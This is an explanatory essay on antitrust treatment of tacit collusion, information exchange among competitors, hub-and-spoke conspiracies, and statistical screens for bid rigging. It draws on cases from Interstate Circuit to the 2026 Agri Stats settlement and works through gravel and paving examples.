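A builder who overpays for gravel loses the same money whether the sellers agreed on the price or just matched each other's posted prices. Scholars have argued for more than sixty years about whether the law should treat the two cases differently.

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Antitrust Division, gave the classic defence of the distinction in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals is doing what any sensible seller does when it considers how they will respond, and that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy". His strongest point was about remedies. If a court found two gravel firms guilty of tacit coordination, it would have to order them to stop, but it is hard to say what that order would require, since the firms could hardly ignore each other when setting prices. If the court instead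 told them to charge no more than their costs justified, it would have to supervise their prices indefinitely. Turner thought that if such industries needed a remedy, it was to break up the largest firms.

Richard Posner, then a young law professor, replied in 1969, 46 years before he wrote the *Text Messaging* opinion. He denied that high prices are inevitable in a market with few sellers, because each seller chooses to restrict its output in the expectation that the others will too, and that choice can be deterred. He compared this behavior to making a contract. When A raises its price to $12 and leaves it there, it is in effect making an offer, and B accepts by matching the price. On this view, the firms have a meeting of minds although they have never spoken, and Section 1 already covers them. A court would not have to design an elaborate order, because fines and damages would give the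 firms a reason to compete, as they do for ordinary cartels.

The contract analogy is clever, but it would also count independent price matching as agreement. B may match A's price because it has accepted an invitation or because matching is its most profitable response, and its conduct looks the same in both cases. The analogy also leaves out the commitment that courts look for, since B can cut its price the next day without breaking a promise.

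Louis Kaplow, also at Harvard, revived the case for reform in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). He would base liability on whether firms had succeeded in coordinating on prices well above the competitive level, however they had done it. He argues that the present rule is aimed at the wrong markets. Two sellers with public prices can coordinate without communicating, so a law that depends on evidence of communication will miss them. It will instead catch a dozen sellers with complicated products, who may need meetings and written schedules to coordinate and may still fail to raise prices very far. The gravel thresholds, two-thirds for two firms and 0.98 for twenty, also suggest that coordination is easier with fewer firms.

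Kaplow praised Posner's 1969 article for its "invaluable illumination". By then Posner had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. A 2018 commentary in Competition Policy International, by a lawyer who had represented Verizon, suggests that Posner could not accept the compliment. In *Text Messaging*, Posner wrote that Kaplow's proposal was not the law "and probably shouldn't be".

Posner's objections in that opinion resemble Turner's. If tacit coordination were illegal, a seller in a concentrated market would not know what price it could safely charge. It might have to prove that its price covered only its costs and a reasonable return, which would turn antitrust law into something like the regulation of electricity rates. A new entrant that charged the going price would itself be a tacit colluder, so the rule could discourage entry that might lower prices. Firms also sometimes follow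 a price leader because they think it understands demand better than they do, and a court would have to separate those cases from the harmful ones.

Kaplow partly answers the worry about measurement by pointing out that courts in ordinary cartel cases already estimate the competitive price to calculate damages. But they usually do so after someone has proved an agreement, and they can often compare prices during the conspiracy with prices before or after it. Kaplow's test would also use the estimate to decide whether the defendants broke the law. An error that now makes an award too large or too small could then make a firm liable when it had only priced sensibly.

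Kaplow's proposal is even harder to adopt under Section 1 as it stands because a violation can be prosecuted as a crime. It is unclear how a manager could obey an order to ignore the fact that a nearby competitor will quickly match any price cut, and few people would want to imprison a manager for taking that into account. His argument is stronger for civil penalties, where a mistake costs money, but Congress used the same words for civil and criminal liability.

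## Sharing information and colluding through a common partner

Competitors can coordinate without meeting. The two gravel firms could each send their invoices to a consultant every month and get back a report on what the other charged. Or a company that does business with both could tell each what the other had promised to do.

Plaintiffs usually offer data swaps between competitors as a plus factor, meaning evidence of a separate agreement on prices. But a promise to swap data is itself an agreement between competitors, so it can violate Section 1 even if nobody agreed on a price. Enforcers have seldom relied on that second theory, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

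### What a rival's invoices are worth

The formula for the gravel firms assumed that each notices the other's price cut within a month. Many real discounts are secret. Suppose B needs *n* months to find out that A is undercutting it. A then earns 180 in each of those months and 60 in every later one, so keeping the price high is at least as good only if

100 ≥ 180(1 − *d*ⁿ) + 60*d*ⁿ = 180 − 120*d*ⁿ

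which means *d*ⁿ ≥ 2/3. With *d* at 0.94, as before, A does better to hold its price if B would notice within six months (0.94⁶ is about 0.69), and better to cut it if B would need seven (0.94⁷ is about 0.65). A consultant who circulates last month's invoices brings *n* down to one. Neither firm has promised to charge anything, but undercutting no longer pays.

The example also shows that the danger of sharing data depends on how old the data are, how many firms contribute and who sees them. Invoices from last year would arrive too late to matter. Averages can hide who cut the price, but only if enough firms contribute. If twenty firms charge $12 a tonne and one drops to $10, the average falls by 10 cents and nobody can tell which firm changed its price. If only two firms contribute, A can work out B's price exactly from the average and its own price. Builders can use a published price list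 to find the cheaper firm, but a report that only the sellers receive helps them match each other's prices without helping buyers compare them.

Some exchanges of information make firms more competitive. A gravel firm that learns its trucks burn a fifth more diesel than the industry average has a reason to fix them, and may then be able to charge less. So courts judge an exchange under the rule of reason unless it is part of an agreement on price.

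### Boxes, wallboard and salaries

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), eighteen companies that shipped about 90 per cent of the cardboard boxes made in the Southeast exchanged price information informally. When one asked another what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the other usually answered and expected the same in return. They had not agreed what to charge, but Justice Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, found a violation. Boxes made to the same specification were practically identical whoever made them, and he concluded that the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range. A seller that knows a rival's quote can match it instead of guessing and perhaps going lower than necessary.

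The data were about as current and specific as possible, but they were unlikely to do much harm in this market because box prices had been falling and the number of manufacturers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought the government had not proved that the exchange reduced competition.

*Container* left some doubt about whether exchanging prices was illegal per se, and *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) made clear that it was not. Prosecutors had charged makers of gypsum board, or drywall, with a conspiracy that included phoning one another to check the prices offered to particular customers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that exchanging price data does not always harm competition and can make a market more efficient, so courts should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. He considered current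 prices the most dangerous kind to exchange.

The companies said they had called rivals to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricts charging competing customers different prices but lets a seller match a rival's lower offer in good faith. Burger rejected the excuse because a seller needs only a reasonable belief that the rival made the offer, and can usually form that belief without calling the rival.

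In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court also decided what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind. The trial judge had told the jurors that if the calls affected prices, the law presumed that the defendants had intended that effect. The Court held that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence and that jurors must decide it for themselves. They may infer it from the evidence, and if prices were affected, it is enough that the defendant knew they probably would be. A manager who only swapped data therefore cannot be convicted merely because prices later rose. Burger worried that a looser rule would deter managers from conduct that was lawful but close to the line. The holding makes little difference to naked price fixing, because lower courts have since treated knowingly joining such an agreement as sufficient intent.

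The leading modern case, *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), concerns pay. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that together employed 80 to 90 per cent of the industry's workforce. She alleged that they had matched comparable jobs, shared detailed data on current and planned salaries through a consultant, and met regularly to discuss the results. They did not show the data to employees, who might have used them to ask for a raise. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let the case proceed. Judge Sonia Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, considered how recent and specific the data were and whether the public could see them. Using a consultant did not by itself make the exchange lawful, since the companies could still use the data they received.

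For thirty years many companies planned their surveys around a federal safe harbour. In policy statements on health care from 1993, the Justice Department and the FTC said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each statistic also had to draw on at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than a quarter of it, and readers could not be able to tell which figures were whose. Lawyers in other industries used the same tests.

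The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. Department officials argued that software could now extract competitive information from data that had once seemed too old or too general. The gravel example partly supports this concern. At a *d* of 0.94, undercutting is still unprofitable with a delay of three or four months, so the age limit alone would not have protected the builders. The requirement of five contributors would have protected them more. In January 2025 the agencies warned, in guidelines on practices that affect workers, that employers can break the law by sharing pay data through a third party or an algorithm. Courts still apply *Gypsum* and *Todd*, so the withdrawal did not make every survey illegal.

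### Fares that nobody could buy yet

Airlines file their fares with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which they own. ATPCO distributes the fares to travel agents and booking systems, so every airline can see every other airline's published fares. In December 1992 the Justice Department sued ATPCO and eight airlines, alleging that the airlines had used the system to negotiate fares.

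Two fields in each fare record made this possible. The first ticket date was when a fare would go on sale, and the last ticket date was when it would end. Suppose airline A charges $300 on a route and wants $330. It files a $330 fare that goes on sale in two weeks and adds a last ticket date to the $300 fare. Nobody can buy the $330 ticket yet, so A loses no customers. If its rivals file the same fare with the same date, the increase takes effect. If one doesn't, A postpones the date or withdraws the fare. A rival can also file $320 instead, and A can lower its proposed fare to match.

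Without the dates, raising a price first is expensive. In the gravel example, the firm that leads gives up 40 in the month before its rival follows. An airline that could announce an increase in advance could find out for free whether the others would join it.

Fare codes and footnotes let airlines link fares on different routes. If airline B offers a cheap fare from Chicago, where airline A has most of its business, A can file an equally cheap fare from Dallas, where B is strong, mark it with the code B used in Chicago and give it an early last ticket date. A travel agent would see only two discounts, but B could read A's fare as an offer to withdraw both.

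Two of the airlines settled when the Department filed the suit, and the other six in 1994. The consent decrees banned first ticket dates and most uses of last ticket dates, and restricted codes that linked fares, though the airlines could still file and read current fares. The airlines had said that advance notice helped travellers, who could buy before a fare rose. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether proposing and answering increases in this way amounted to an agreement. But exchanging proposals looks more like the assurances courts require than silently matching a rival's current price does.

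Those decrees expired in 2003 and 2004, according to two complaints that ticket buyers filed in Virginia and Seattle in November 2026. Levine (2026), in *Airlines Sued Over Shared Fare Data Through ATPCO*, describes the new allegations, which no court has tested. The buyers allege that ATPCO and its subsidiary 3Victors pool private records of what travellers search for and what each airline offers them, including fares generated for a single search. They don't object to airlines watching published fares. One 3Victors product allegedly flags "anomalies", where an airline's fare differs from its rivals', and ranks them by their effect on revenue. Hagens Berman, the law firm that filed the Seattle suit, says in *Airline Pricing Information-Exchange* (2026) that airlines on ATPCO's board or using its competitive pricing tools carry roughly 80 per cent of domestic passengers.

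If the buyers are right about the data, a few large sellers are exchanging current, specific and nonpublic information. Their evidence of harm is weaker so far. According to the Virginia complaint, average one-way fares on 693 routes rose 30.7 per cent between early 2022 and early 2026. But the complaint alleges only that the arrangement began by July 2023 at the latest, and inflation and the recovery from the pandemic also raised fares during the period.

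### Agri Stats and the price of turkey

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, took prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems, standardised them and sold the processors detailed reports. Restaurants, grocers and distributors could not buy the reports, according to the Justice Department. *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation*, a July 2026 opinion by Judge Sunil Harjani of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes the reports turkey producers received. Some covered the cost of breeding, raising and slaughtering birds. One sales book compared each plant's prices with a national average for similar products and ranked the plants, and another made the comparison for each customer. The reports listed the participants but did not show which competitor each figure came from. Between 80 and 95 per cent of the industry subscribed.

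Suppose a producer sells turkey breast to a grocery chain for $1.90 a pound and learns from a report that the average price is $2.00. It can ask for another 10 cents with less fear of losing the account. A grocer paying $2.10 could use the same report to ask for a discount, but doesn't have it.

The Justice Department and six States sued Agri Stats in a case that began in 2023. In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota refused to end the case before trial, finding "numerous issues of material fact" (Vasant, 2026, *Agri Stats must face May 4 trial in DOJ antitrust suit*). On May 7 the Department filed a proposed settlement. Agri Stats would have to stop distributing sales reports and nonpublic prices, stop reporting production, costs and labour by company or plant, and observe limits on how recent its data could be. It would also have to offer most of what it distributes to any interested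 American buyer, and a monitor would check its compliance. (The Department has also limited the data that rent software can use.) The Federal Register published the terms in June, opening 60 days of public comment (*United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc*, 2026). The settlement becomes a binding judgment only if Tunheim finds it in the public interest.

WilmerHale regards the settlement as important guidance on how enforcers now judge exchanges. The settlement's terms address every feature that made the gravel invoices dangerous except the number of sellers, which Agri Stats cannot change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company's president said its work had made chicken producers more efficient and chicken more affordable. The antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner told Agri-Pulse that "there should be no Agri Stats". If lower costs were the main benefit, the ban on sales reports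 should do processors little harm, because a plant can learn that it wastes feed without knowing what its rivals charge.

Private buyers of turkey had less success with the same theory. They alleged that producers had agreed to cut supply in 2008–09 and 2012–13, and separately that exchanging data through Agri Stats was illegal in itself. In July Harjani sent the supply claim to trial against Butterball, the Jennie-O companies and Prestage, relying partly on emails between competitors about supply cuts. He dismissed the data-exchange claim against all five producer groups whose motions he was deciding.

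Harjani's main reason was a lack of evidence that the producers had used the reports as the buyers suggested. Butterball had matched competitors to their figures in some reports, and Jennie-O had made some attempts, but the buyers found no sign that Prestage or Foster had tried. In similar litigation over pork, there was evidence that producers had tried to identify one another's figures and had succeeded an estimated 60 per cent of the time. Harjani also distinguished *Container*, because rivals in that case gave each other their latest prices directly, while Agri Stats had combined the producers' prices into national averages.

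His point about anonymity is persuasive against the theory that producers used the reports to catch cheats, since a firm has to know whom to punish. It matters less for the theory that they used the reports to find prices they could raise, because the producer in the example needs only the average. The buyers still had to show that producers had used the reports this way and that it had harmed competition, and their sixty-page brief gave the whole claim five pages. Another plaintiff with better evidence might win.

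In October 2026 a further ruling let some large buyers who had sued separately take claims against Tyson and one other company to trial, while other defendants won, according to Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*. Companies that bought turkey directly from the producers had already settled their class action. On November 24 the court gave final approval to about $90 million in settlements with six producers and Agri Stats, but the settlements did not establish that anyone had broken the law, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026).

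### The hub, the spokes and the rim

Some of the turkey buyers also argued that Agri Stats was the hub of a conspiracy. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) each deal with a common partner (the hub), usually an agent, supplier or customer. To prove a per se violation, the plaintiff must also show that the competitors agreed with one another. The Third Circuit calls this horizontal agreement the rim.

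In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a rim, an agreement among competing film distributors, from their response to a letter. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed an agreement. The manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains had written to eight distributors in 1934. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for films that his own cinemas had first shown for 40 cents or more, and from showing those films in double bills. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew that its rivals had received the same demand. The distributors went along, although the terms broke sharply with past practice. A distributor that imposed the terms alone could lose business to the others, while all of them could gain if they acted together.

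In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the hub was a retailer that passed assurances between the spokes, its suppliers. Warehouse clubs such as Costco had begun to sell toys at low prices, and Toys "R" Us, then the dominant toy chain, wanted manufacturers to keep their ordinary products out of the clubs. The manufacturers were reluctant to give up a profitable outlet if competitors would take the sales. Toys "R" Us therefore told each one that the others were agreeing, and manufacturers said they had accepted for that reason. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's finding of a horizontal agreement among the manufacturers to boycott the clubs.

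The evidence showed that the manufacturers' promises to Toys "R" Us to stop supplying the warehouse clubs depended on their competitors' promises. This dependence formed the rim, meaning the agreement among the manufacturers themselves. A manufacturer that stopped only because it feared losing its biggest customer would have had reason to do so whatever its competitors did.

Apple played a similar role in *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015). Amazon was selling many new e-books for $9.99, and the big publishers wanted higher prices. Apple, preparing to open its own e-book store in 2010, offered them contracts that let the publisher set the price, usually up to $12.99 or $14.99, and gave Apple 30 per cent. Each publisher also had to match in Apple's store the lowest price at any other retailer. If Amazon kept selling a book at $9.99, the publisher would have to sell it through Apple at that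 price too and would keep about $7. The publishers therefore needed to control Amazon's prices as well, but a publisher that demanded this alone risked retaliation from Amazon, which sold most e-books. Apple kept the publishers informed about who else was signing. Five signed within days of one another and pressed Amazon to accept similar terms, and e-book prices rose.

The Second Circuit held by two votes to one that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among the publishers. Judge Debra Ann Livingston applied the per se rule to Apple as well, although it did not compete with the publishers, because it had joined their horizontal agreement. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, would have used the rule of reason because Apple was a newcomer challenging a retailer with about 90 per cent of the market. More competition among retailers was a benefit, but Apple could have offered each publisher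 the same contract without helping them to act together.

Without a rim connecting the competitors, a hub has only a set of vertical contracts. Suppose a builder signs separate contracts with both gravel firms, and each firm promises not to charge other customers less than $12 a tonne. If A would have signed regardless of what B did, A has made a commitment only to the builder. The two contracts might still harm competition, especially if they cover most of the county's gravel, but a court would judge them under the rule of reason. If A signs only because the builder assures it that B is signing on the same condition, the firms have fixed prices just as if they had agreed directly.

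The turkey buyers could not prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the producers themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found no evidence that Agri Stats had told producers to raise prices or assured any of them that the others would. The producers also had not abruptly changed their behaviour, as the film distributors and toy makers had. Judge Harjani questioned whether Agri Stats could be a hub, since it neither bought nor sold turkey and did not stand to gain from higher prices as Toys "R" Us did from the boycott. The parties had barely argued the point, so he left it open. Three weeks later the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City hotel guests pursue a hub-and-spoke claim in which the alleged hub sold only software.

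## Warning signs and statistical tests

In the cases so far, investigators found most of the emails and text messages only after something prompted them to look. A town that hires pavers sees only bids, prices and paperwork, and occasionally hears a careless remark. The Justice Department publishes several lists of warning signs for buyers, and economists have turned some of these signs into statistical tests.

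### What a buyer can notice

Firms that have agreed to lose do not need to work out realistic prices, so if the chosen winner has told them what figure to stay above, the lowest bid may be well below the rest. The Department of Justice's *Preventing and Detecting Bid Rigging, Price Fixing, and Market Allocation*, a guide for officials rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, lists this gap as a warning sign. It also lists bids that are all very close together, because the bidders may have known one another's prices. Many possible sets of bids would show one sign or the other, so a buyer can learn little from the spacing of a single set.

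Comparing a firm's bids on different jobs is more informative. Suppose a contractor bids $150 a cubic yard for concrete on one job and $210 on another at a similar site in the same month. The contractor may have padded the second bid because it was another firm's turn to win, or it may have been short of trucks.

Prices that fall whenever a new bidder turns up are suspicious because a cartel can't count on a stranger to cooperate, as with the fourth paver in the road example. But honest bidders also lower their prices when they expect more competition.

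It is suspicious when a supplier charges local customers more than distant ones. Distant customers cost more to serve because of haulage, so a lower price for them suggests that the supplier faces real competition far from home and little nearby. Another possible explanation is that the supplier has a half-empty truck going that way. It is also suspicious when competitors take turns announcing price increases. A gravel firm that goes first loses business until its rival follows, and a cartel can share those losses by changing who goes first each time. When prices rise together, the innocent explanation is usually a shared cost such as diesel, so the Department's lists emphasize increases that costs do not explain.

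Documents can reveal bid rigging because the winner sometimes prepares the losers' bids as well. Bids from different companies may share a fax number, a spelling mistake or metadata, the hidden record of who created a file. In the Guam typhoon-repair case, supposedly independent bids came with letters containing the same sentence: "Please give us a call us if you have any question." Federal officials who had attended Justice Department training recognised that the shared error might indicate bid rigging, according to a US government note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens* (2013).

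Identical figures in competing bids are weaker evidence of collusion than identical mistakes. Two roofers who buy from the same supplier may have copied its quote for shingles into their bids. In an archived manual, the U.S. Department of Justice accepts this explanation for some items but tells investigators to be critical of identical prices for services, since each firm should have worked those out for itself.

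A salesperson who says "that customer belongs to them" may be describing a promise not to compete. The salesperson might also only mean that the rival has served the customer for twenty years and is unlikely to lose the account. Such a prediction is lawful, and a buyer can test it by asking for a quote anyway. Other warning signs in the Department's training slides include mentions of "courtesy" bids, "throwing in a number" and knowing a competitor's price in advance.

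Besides few sellers, standard products and repeated purchases, the market conditions the Department lists include a lack of substitutes, rush or emergency work, and competitors who know each other socially or have worked for the same companies. These make a cartel easier to organise or harder for the buyer to escape. Many honest markets have them too, so they are not evidence that anyone colluded. They mainly help an investigator decide how seriously to take the other signs.

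### How often honest bidders take turns

The Justice Department's primer says that a strict rotation of winning bids "defies the law of chance". How unlikely such a rotation is to occur by chance depends on the number of bidders and contracts.

Suppose four equally strong firms bid honestly for eight contracts, and each has a one-in-four chance of winning any contract, regardless of who won the earlier ones. In a fixed-order rotation, the first four contracts go to four different firms and the next four repeat that order, as in B, D, A, C, B, D, A, C.

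Four contracts can go to four firms in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them every firm wins once. The chance that the first four contracts produce some rotation is therefore 24/256, or about 9 per cent. The next four must then repeat exactly that order, which is only one of the 256 possibilities. The chance of both is

24/256 × 1/256 = 24/65,536 ≈ 1/2,731

Even at those odds, the chance that a perfect rotation reflects a cartel depends on how common such cartels are. Among 10,000 honest markets of this kind, about four would show a perfect rotation by luck. If another 50 markets contain cartels that rotate in this way, an investigator who opens every flagged case will be right 50 times in 54. If only two do, she will be right twice in six.

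She would probably look for other patterns too. The Katrina guide tells officials to watch for equal numbers of contracts, equal dollar volumes and territories, and then "any pattern (many are possible)". If she checked for twenty patterns, each as rare as the rotation, up to 73 of the 10,000 honest markets would show at least one.

The calculation also favors her by assuming that each contract's outcome is independent of earlier ones. A paver that won last month has a busy crew and may bid high this month, while an idle rival cuts its price to find work. Honest firms with limited capacity can therefore take turns winning more often than the calculation predicts.

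The sign is still useful. In one case described in the OECD note, auditors noticed that two suppliers of nylon filament to a federal prison had each won half the contracts every year. If there were eight contracts a year (an invented number), two equal rivals would split them evenly by chance in 27 per cent of years, but three years running only 2 per cent of the time. The auditors reported the split to the Justice Department, which investigated, found proof of collusion, and successfully prosecuted both suppliers and their executives.

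### Collecting identical bids

The federal government tried to screen for cartels on a large scale long before it had the computers to do it well. In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered agencies to send the Justice Department any evidence of collusive or identical bidding. President Kennedy issued a similar order in 1961, after prosecutors had uncovered bid rigging among makers of heavy electrical equipment. President Reagan ended the reporting programme in 1983. The Justice Department told Congress that it had been "unable to document even one case" that began with a lead from the programme.

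Identical bids can make sense for a cartel. If every member bids the same amount, the buyer has to choose by lot or some rule other than price, and the members share the work without meeting to decide who wins. But sellers of a standard product with a published price list may also tie, and the agencies that forwarded the bids had little expertise in distinguishing such ties from collusion.

### Tests that start from costs

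A screen is a statistical test "designed to detect conspiracies" (Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications*). Many of the more convincing screens check whether bids respond to costs as they should if the bidders were not colluding.

In 1993, Robert Porter and Douglas Zona tested losing bids for signs of collusion, using state highway contracts on Long Island. In an honest auction, a firm's costs should affect its bid whether it wins or loses. If paving firm B has lower costs than firm C, B should usually bid less than C even when firm A beats them both. But if B and C are submitting cover bids, which are meant to lose, they can bid almost any amount above A's. Porter and Zona knew from a prosecution which firms to suspect. Among the other firms, measures of cost, such as how much work a firm already had, helped predict the order of the losing bids.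 Among the suspects, those measures helped explain the lowest bid but not how the higher ones ranked.

Their 1999 study of milk contracts for Ohio schools compared dairies' bids with the distance from plant to school. Most dairies bid more for schools farther away, as expected when milk travels by truck. The suspected dairies tended to bid less for distant schools than for nearby ones, which the Justice Department lists as a warning sign. Porter and Zona estimated that collusion had raised prices by about 6.5 per cent on average. Both studies compared suspected firms with firms presumed honest, and an investigator may have no such comparison group if everyone in the market has joined the cartel.

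Another test uses auctions that the buyer has to repeat. *Collusion in Public Procurement*, a National Bureau of Economic Research survey, describes work by Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi on Japanese auctions in which the buyer sets a secret maximum price. If all the bids exceed it, the firms bid again. Suppose the lowest bid is ¥100 million and the next is ¥101 million. If the firms are competing honestly, a lead that small depends a good deal on luck, so the runner-up should often underbid the leader in the second round. A cartel, however, has to keep its chosen winner lowest. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that the lowest bidder nearly always stayed lowest, even after a tiny lead, while second- and third-place firms whose bids were just as close swapped places about half the time. A lasting cost advantage would not easily explain why only first place was so stable.

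The same logic applies to the paver whose crew is busy. If firms win because they are idle, those that barely win and those that barely lose should have about the same amount of work in hand. If the narrow winners consistently have less work, even as the difference between the bids approaches zero, someone may be assigning the jobs.

### Prices that hardly move

The variance screen needs only a series of prices and flags those that are unusually steady. *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, a set of slides by Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor for an early version of their study, compared prices before and after the collapse of a conspiracy to rig bids for fish sold to the military. The average price fell by 23 per cent after the collapse. The standard deviation of the price, which measures how much it moves around its average, was 0.68 times that of the suppliers' cost during the conspiracy and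 1.66 times afterwards. The published paper, *A variance screen for collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2006), put the fall in price at 16 per cent and the rise in its standard deviation at more than 200 per cent.

Cartel prices may be steady because each change requires new talks, which risk discovery. If a member says it must cut its price because its own costs have fallen, the others can't easily tell whether it is cheating, and a rule against price changes also avoids that dispute. Competing suppliers can respond to changes in the price of fish without anyone's consent.

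The steadiness of prices is easier to measure than whether they are too high, because an investigator looking for high prices needs a benchmark, and sellers' costs are hard to observe. But steady prices can also have ordinary causes, such as long contracts or an annual catalogue.

This study's evidence for the screen comes from a single cartel. The researchers also looked for clusters of petrol stations with unusually steady retail prices and found none that suggested collusion. Their data covered only 140 of 400 stations, and since nobody knew of a cartel there, the search could not show whether the screen would have caught one.

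According to the Justice Department, a fish company executive who faced prison for tax evasion told prosecutors about rigged bids for fresh fish sold to the Defense Department. The information led to a dozen convictions and a shorter sentence for the executive.

### Training a computer on known cartels

Machine-learning screens are trained to find combinations of statistical measures of the bids that distinguish auctions a cartel rigged from auctions that were apparently honest. One common measure divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. Suppose four pavers bid $1.24 million, $1.29 million, $1.30 million and $1.31 million. The gap is $50,000 and the standard deviation is $10,000, so the measure is 5. For bids of $1.05 million, $1.08 million, $1.13 million and $1.19 million, it is about 0.5. The higher figure might result if the three losing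 firms had been told to bid above the same number.

Martin Huber and David Imhof tested this approach on Swiss construction contracts in 2019. Their programs correctly classified more than 84 per cent of the auctions held out from training. A program this accurate could still be wrong about most of the auctions it flags, because most auctions are probably honest. Suppose it is right 84 per cent of the time about both rigged and honest auctions, and 500 of 10,000 auctions are rigged. It will flag 420 of the rigged auctions and 1,520 of the 9,500 honest ones, so only 22 per cent of the auctions it flags will be rigged. An agency can set a stricter threshold for flagging auctions, but it will then miss more cartels.

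Huber and Imhof, with Rieko Ishii, later applied the method to a cartel in Okinawa. Programs trained and tested on Japanese auctions classified 88 to 97 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when programs trained on Swiss auctions were tested on Japanese ones, or the reverse, partly because honest Japanese auctions resembled rigged Swiss ones.

Researchers can label an auction "rigged" only if somebody has caught the cartel, so a program trained on these labels may learn the habits of cartels that were careless or had a member who talked. Some of its "honest" examples may come from undetected cartels, which would teach it to treat their bidding as honest. More training data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

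Cartels can also change their behavior once they know what investigators measure. In a field experiment, economists showed a random group of Japanese firms evidence of bid rigging. Afterwards the firms' bids passed the economists' test, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had hidden it better. In one theoretical model, though, avoiding suspiciously close bids makes it harder for a cartel to stop its members from cheating, and some cartels fall apart.

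Screens have started at least one successful case. In Switzerland, officials used a set of screens to isolate a group of firms whose bids suggested cover bidding and rotation. The Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation and sanctioned the firms in 2016.

### The Procurement Collusion Strike Force

In its 2013 note for the OECD, the Justice Department said it had no plans to put investigators back into screening. Screens could not distinguish a cartel from tacit coordination, and little was known about their error rates. The data were expensive to assemble, and the Department did not believe it could compel companies to hand them over just for screening.

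The government already has a large set of data in its own purchasing records. In November 2019 the Department of Justice created the Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which brings together the Antitrust Division, federal prosecutors' offices, the FBI and the inspectors general who audit federal agencies. It covers grants and federal, state and local contracts. According to the Department's *Procurement Collusion Strike Force* page, the strike force's Data Analytics Project has worked since 2020 to identify signs of collusion in procurement data for investigators to follow up.

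The Strike Force had opened almost 200 investigations by June 2026, according to a US note in the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). Daniel Glad said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that it had trained more than 47,000 agents and compliance professionals and produced more than 85 convictions. Its cases made up 46 per cent of the Antitrust Division's open criminal matters in March 2026, he said in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*.

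These totals do not separate cases that began with data analysis from those that began with a tip or a trained official, so they provide little evidence of how well the screens work. Glad gives most of the credit to training, because officials who learn the warning signs report what they see, and those reports lead to investigations.

The Transportation Department's inspector general used government records to screen highway contracts for signs of cover bidding. *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson 2026) reports that the audit found such signs in at least one in three of the contracts reviewed, and that the estimated extra cost was about $1.19 billion. The flagged contracts cost 5.2 to 10.2 per cent more than a competitive range, according to Infotech, which sells construction software. The $1.19 billion is not a measured loss from collusion, because some of the flagged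 losing bidders may have been busy firms that bid high to stay on a bidders' list, and a difficult site can also raise the price.

The inspector general also recommended that officials rely less on past prices when they estimate what a project should cost. If a cartel raised the price of the last ten roads, an estimate based on those roads will make the cartel's next bid look normal.

Halvorson argues that the main obstacles are institutional. Auditors usually review one purchase at a time, while bid rotation shows up only across many purchases and years. Records are in separate systems, and often no official is responsible for checking whether bidders are really competing. Agencies also need to keep the losing bids, because cover bids don't appear in a list of winners and prices.

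It is unclear how the Strike Force will fit with the Justice Department's newer fraud units. In August 2026 the Department opened a National Fraud Detection Center to combine agencies' information and look for schemes that span several programmes. *DOJ Unveils National Fraud Detection Center* (Bennet, 2026) lists the FBI and many inspectors general among the Center's members, but not the Antitrust Division or the Transportation Department's inspector general. Morrison Foerster had noted in April that some people wondered whether a new fraud unit would take over the Strike Force's work.

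### When a program changes the price every hour

Suppose two gravel firms each change their prices once a month, each independently picking one of 20 working days at random. The chance that they pick the same day is one in 20, and the chance that they do so six months in a row is one in 64 million. A builder who noticed six matches in a row would have good reason to ask why. But if both firms use programs that update prices every hour, both change prices every day, so matching dates don't suggest collusion.

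Identical prices are also much weaker evidence of collusion when software sets them. If B's program checks A's website every minute and matches the price it finds, the two prices will be the same nearly all day without any contact between the firms. The variance screen may miss a cartel whose program raises and lowers prices with demand, because those prices can move about as much as competitive ones. Shared wording and metadata are weaker evidence if several contractors prepare their bids with the same software.

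In his May speech, Glad argued that automation nevertheless makes collusion easier to detect, because each bid, change of settings and question to a language model can leave a record. Four kinds of record seem most useful when the collusion involves pricing software.

The data feed shows what information goes into the program. If A's program reads only the price on B's website, it uses information that any builder can see, but if it receives B's invoices, the firms are exchanging nonpublic data.

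The acceptance rate is the share of recommended prices that a firm uses. A high rate may mean that managers have agreed to follow the program, or that the program gives good advice and they would rather spend their time on other work. It is stronger evidence of such an agreement if A keeps accepting $12 a tonne while half its trucks stand idle and it believes a lower price would win more work.

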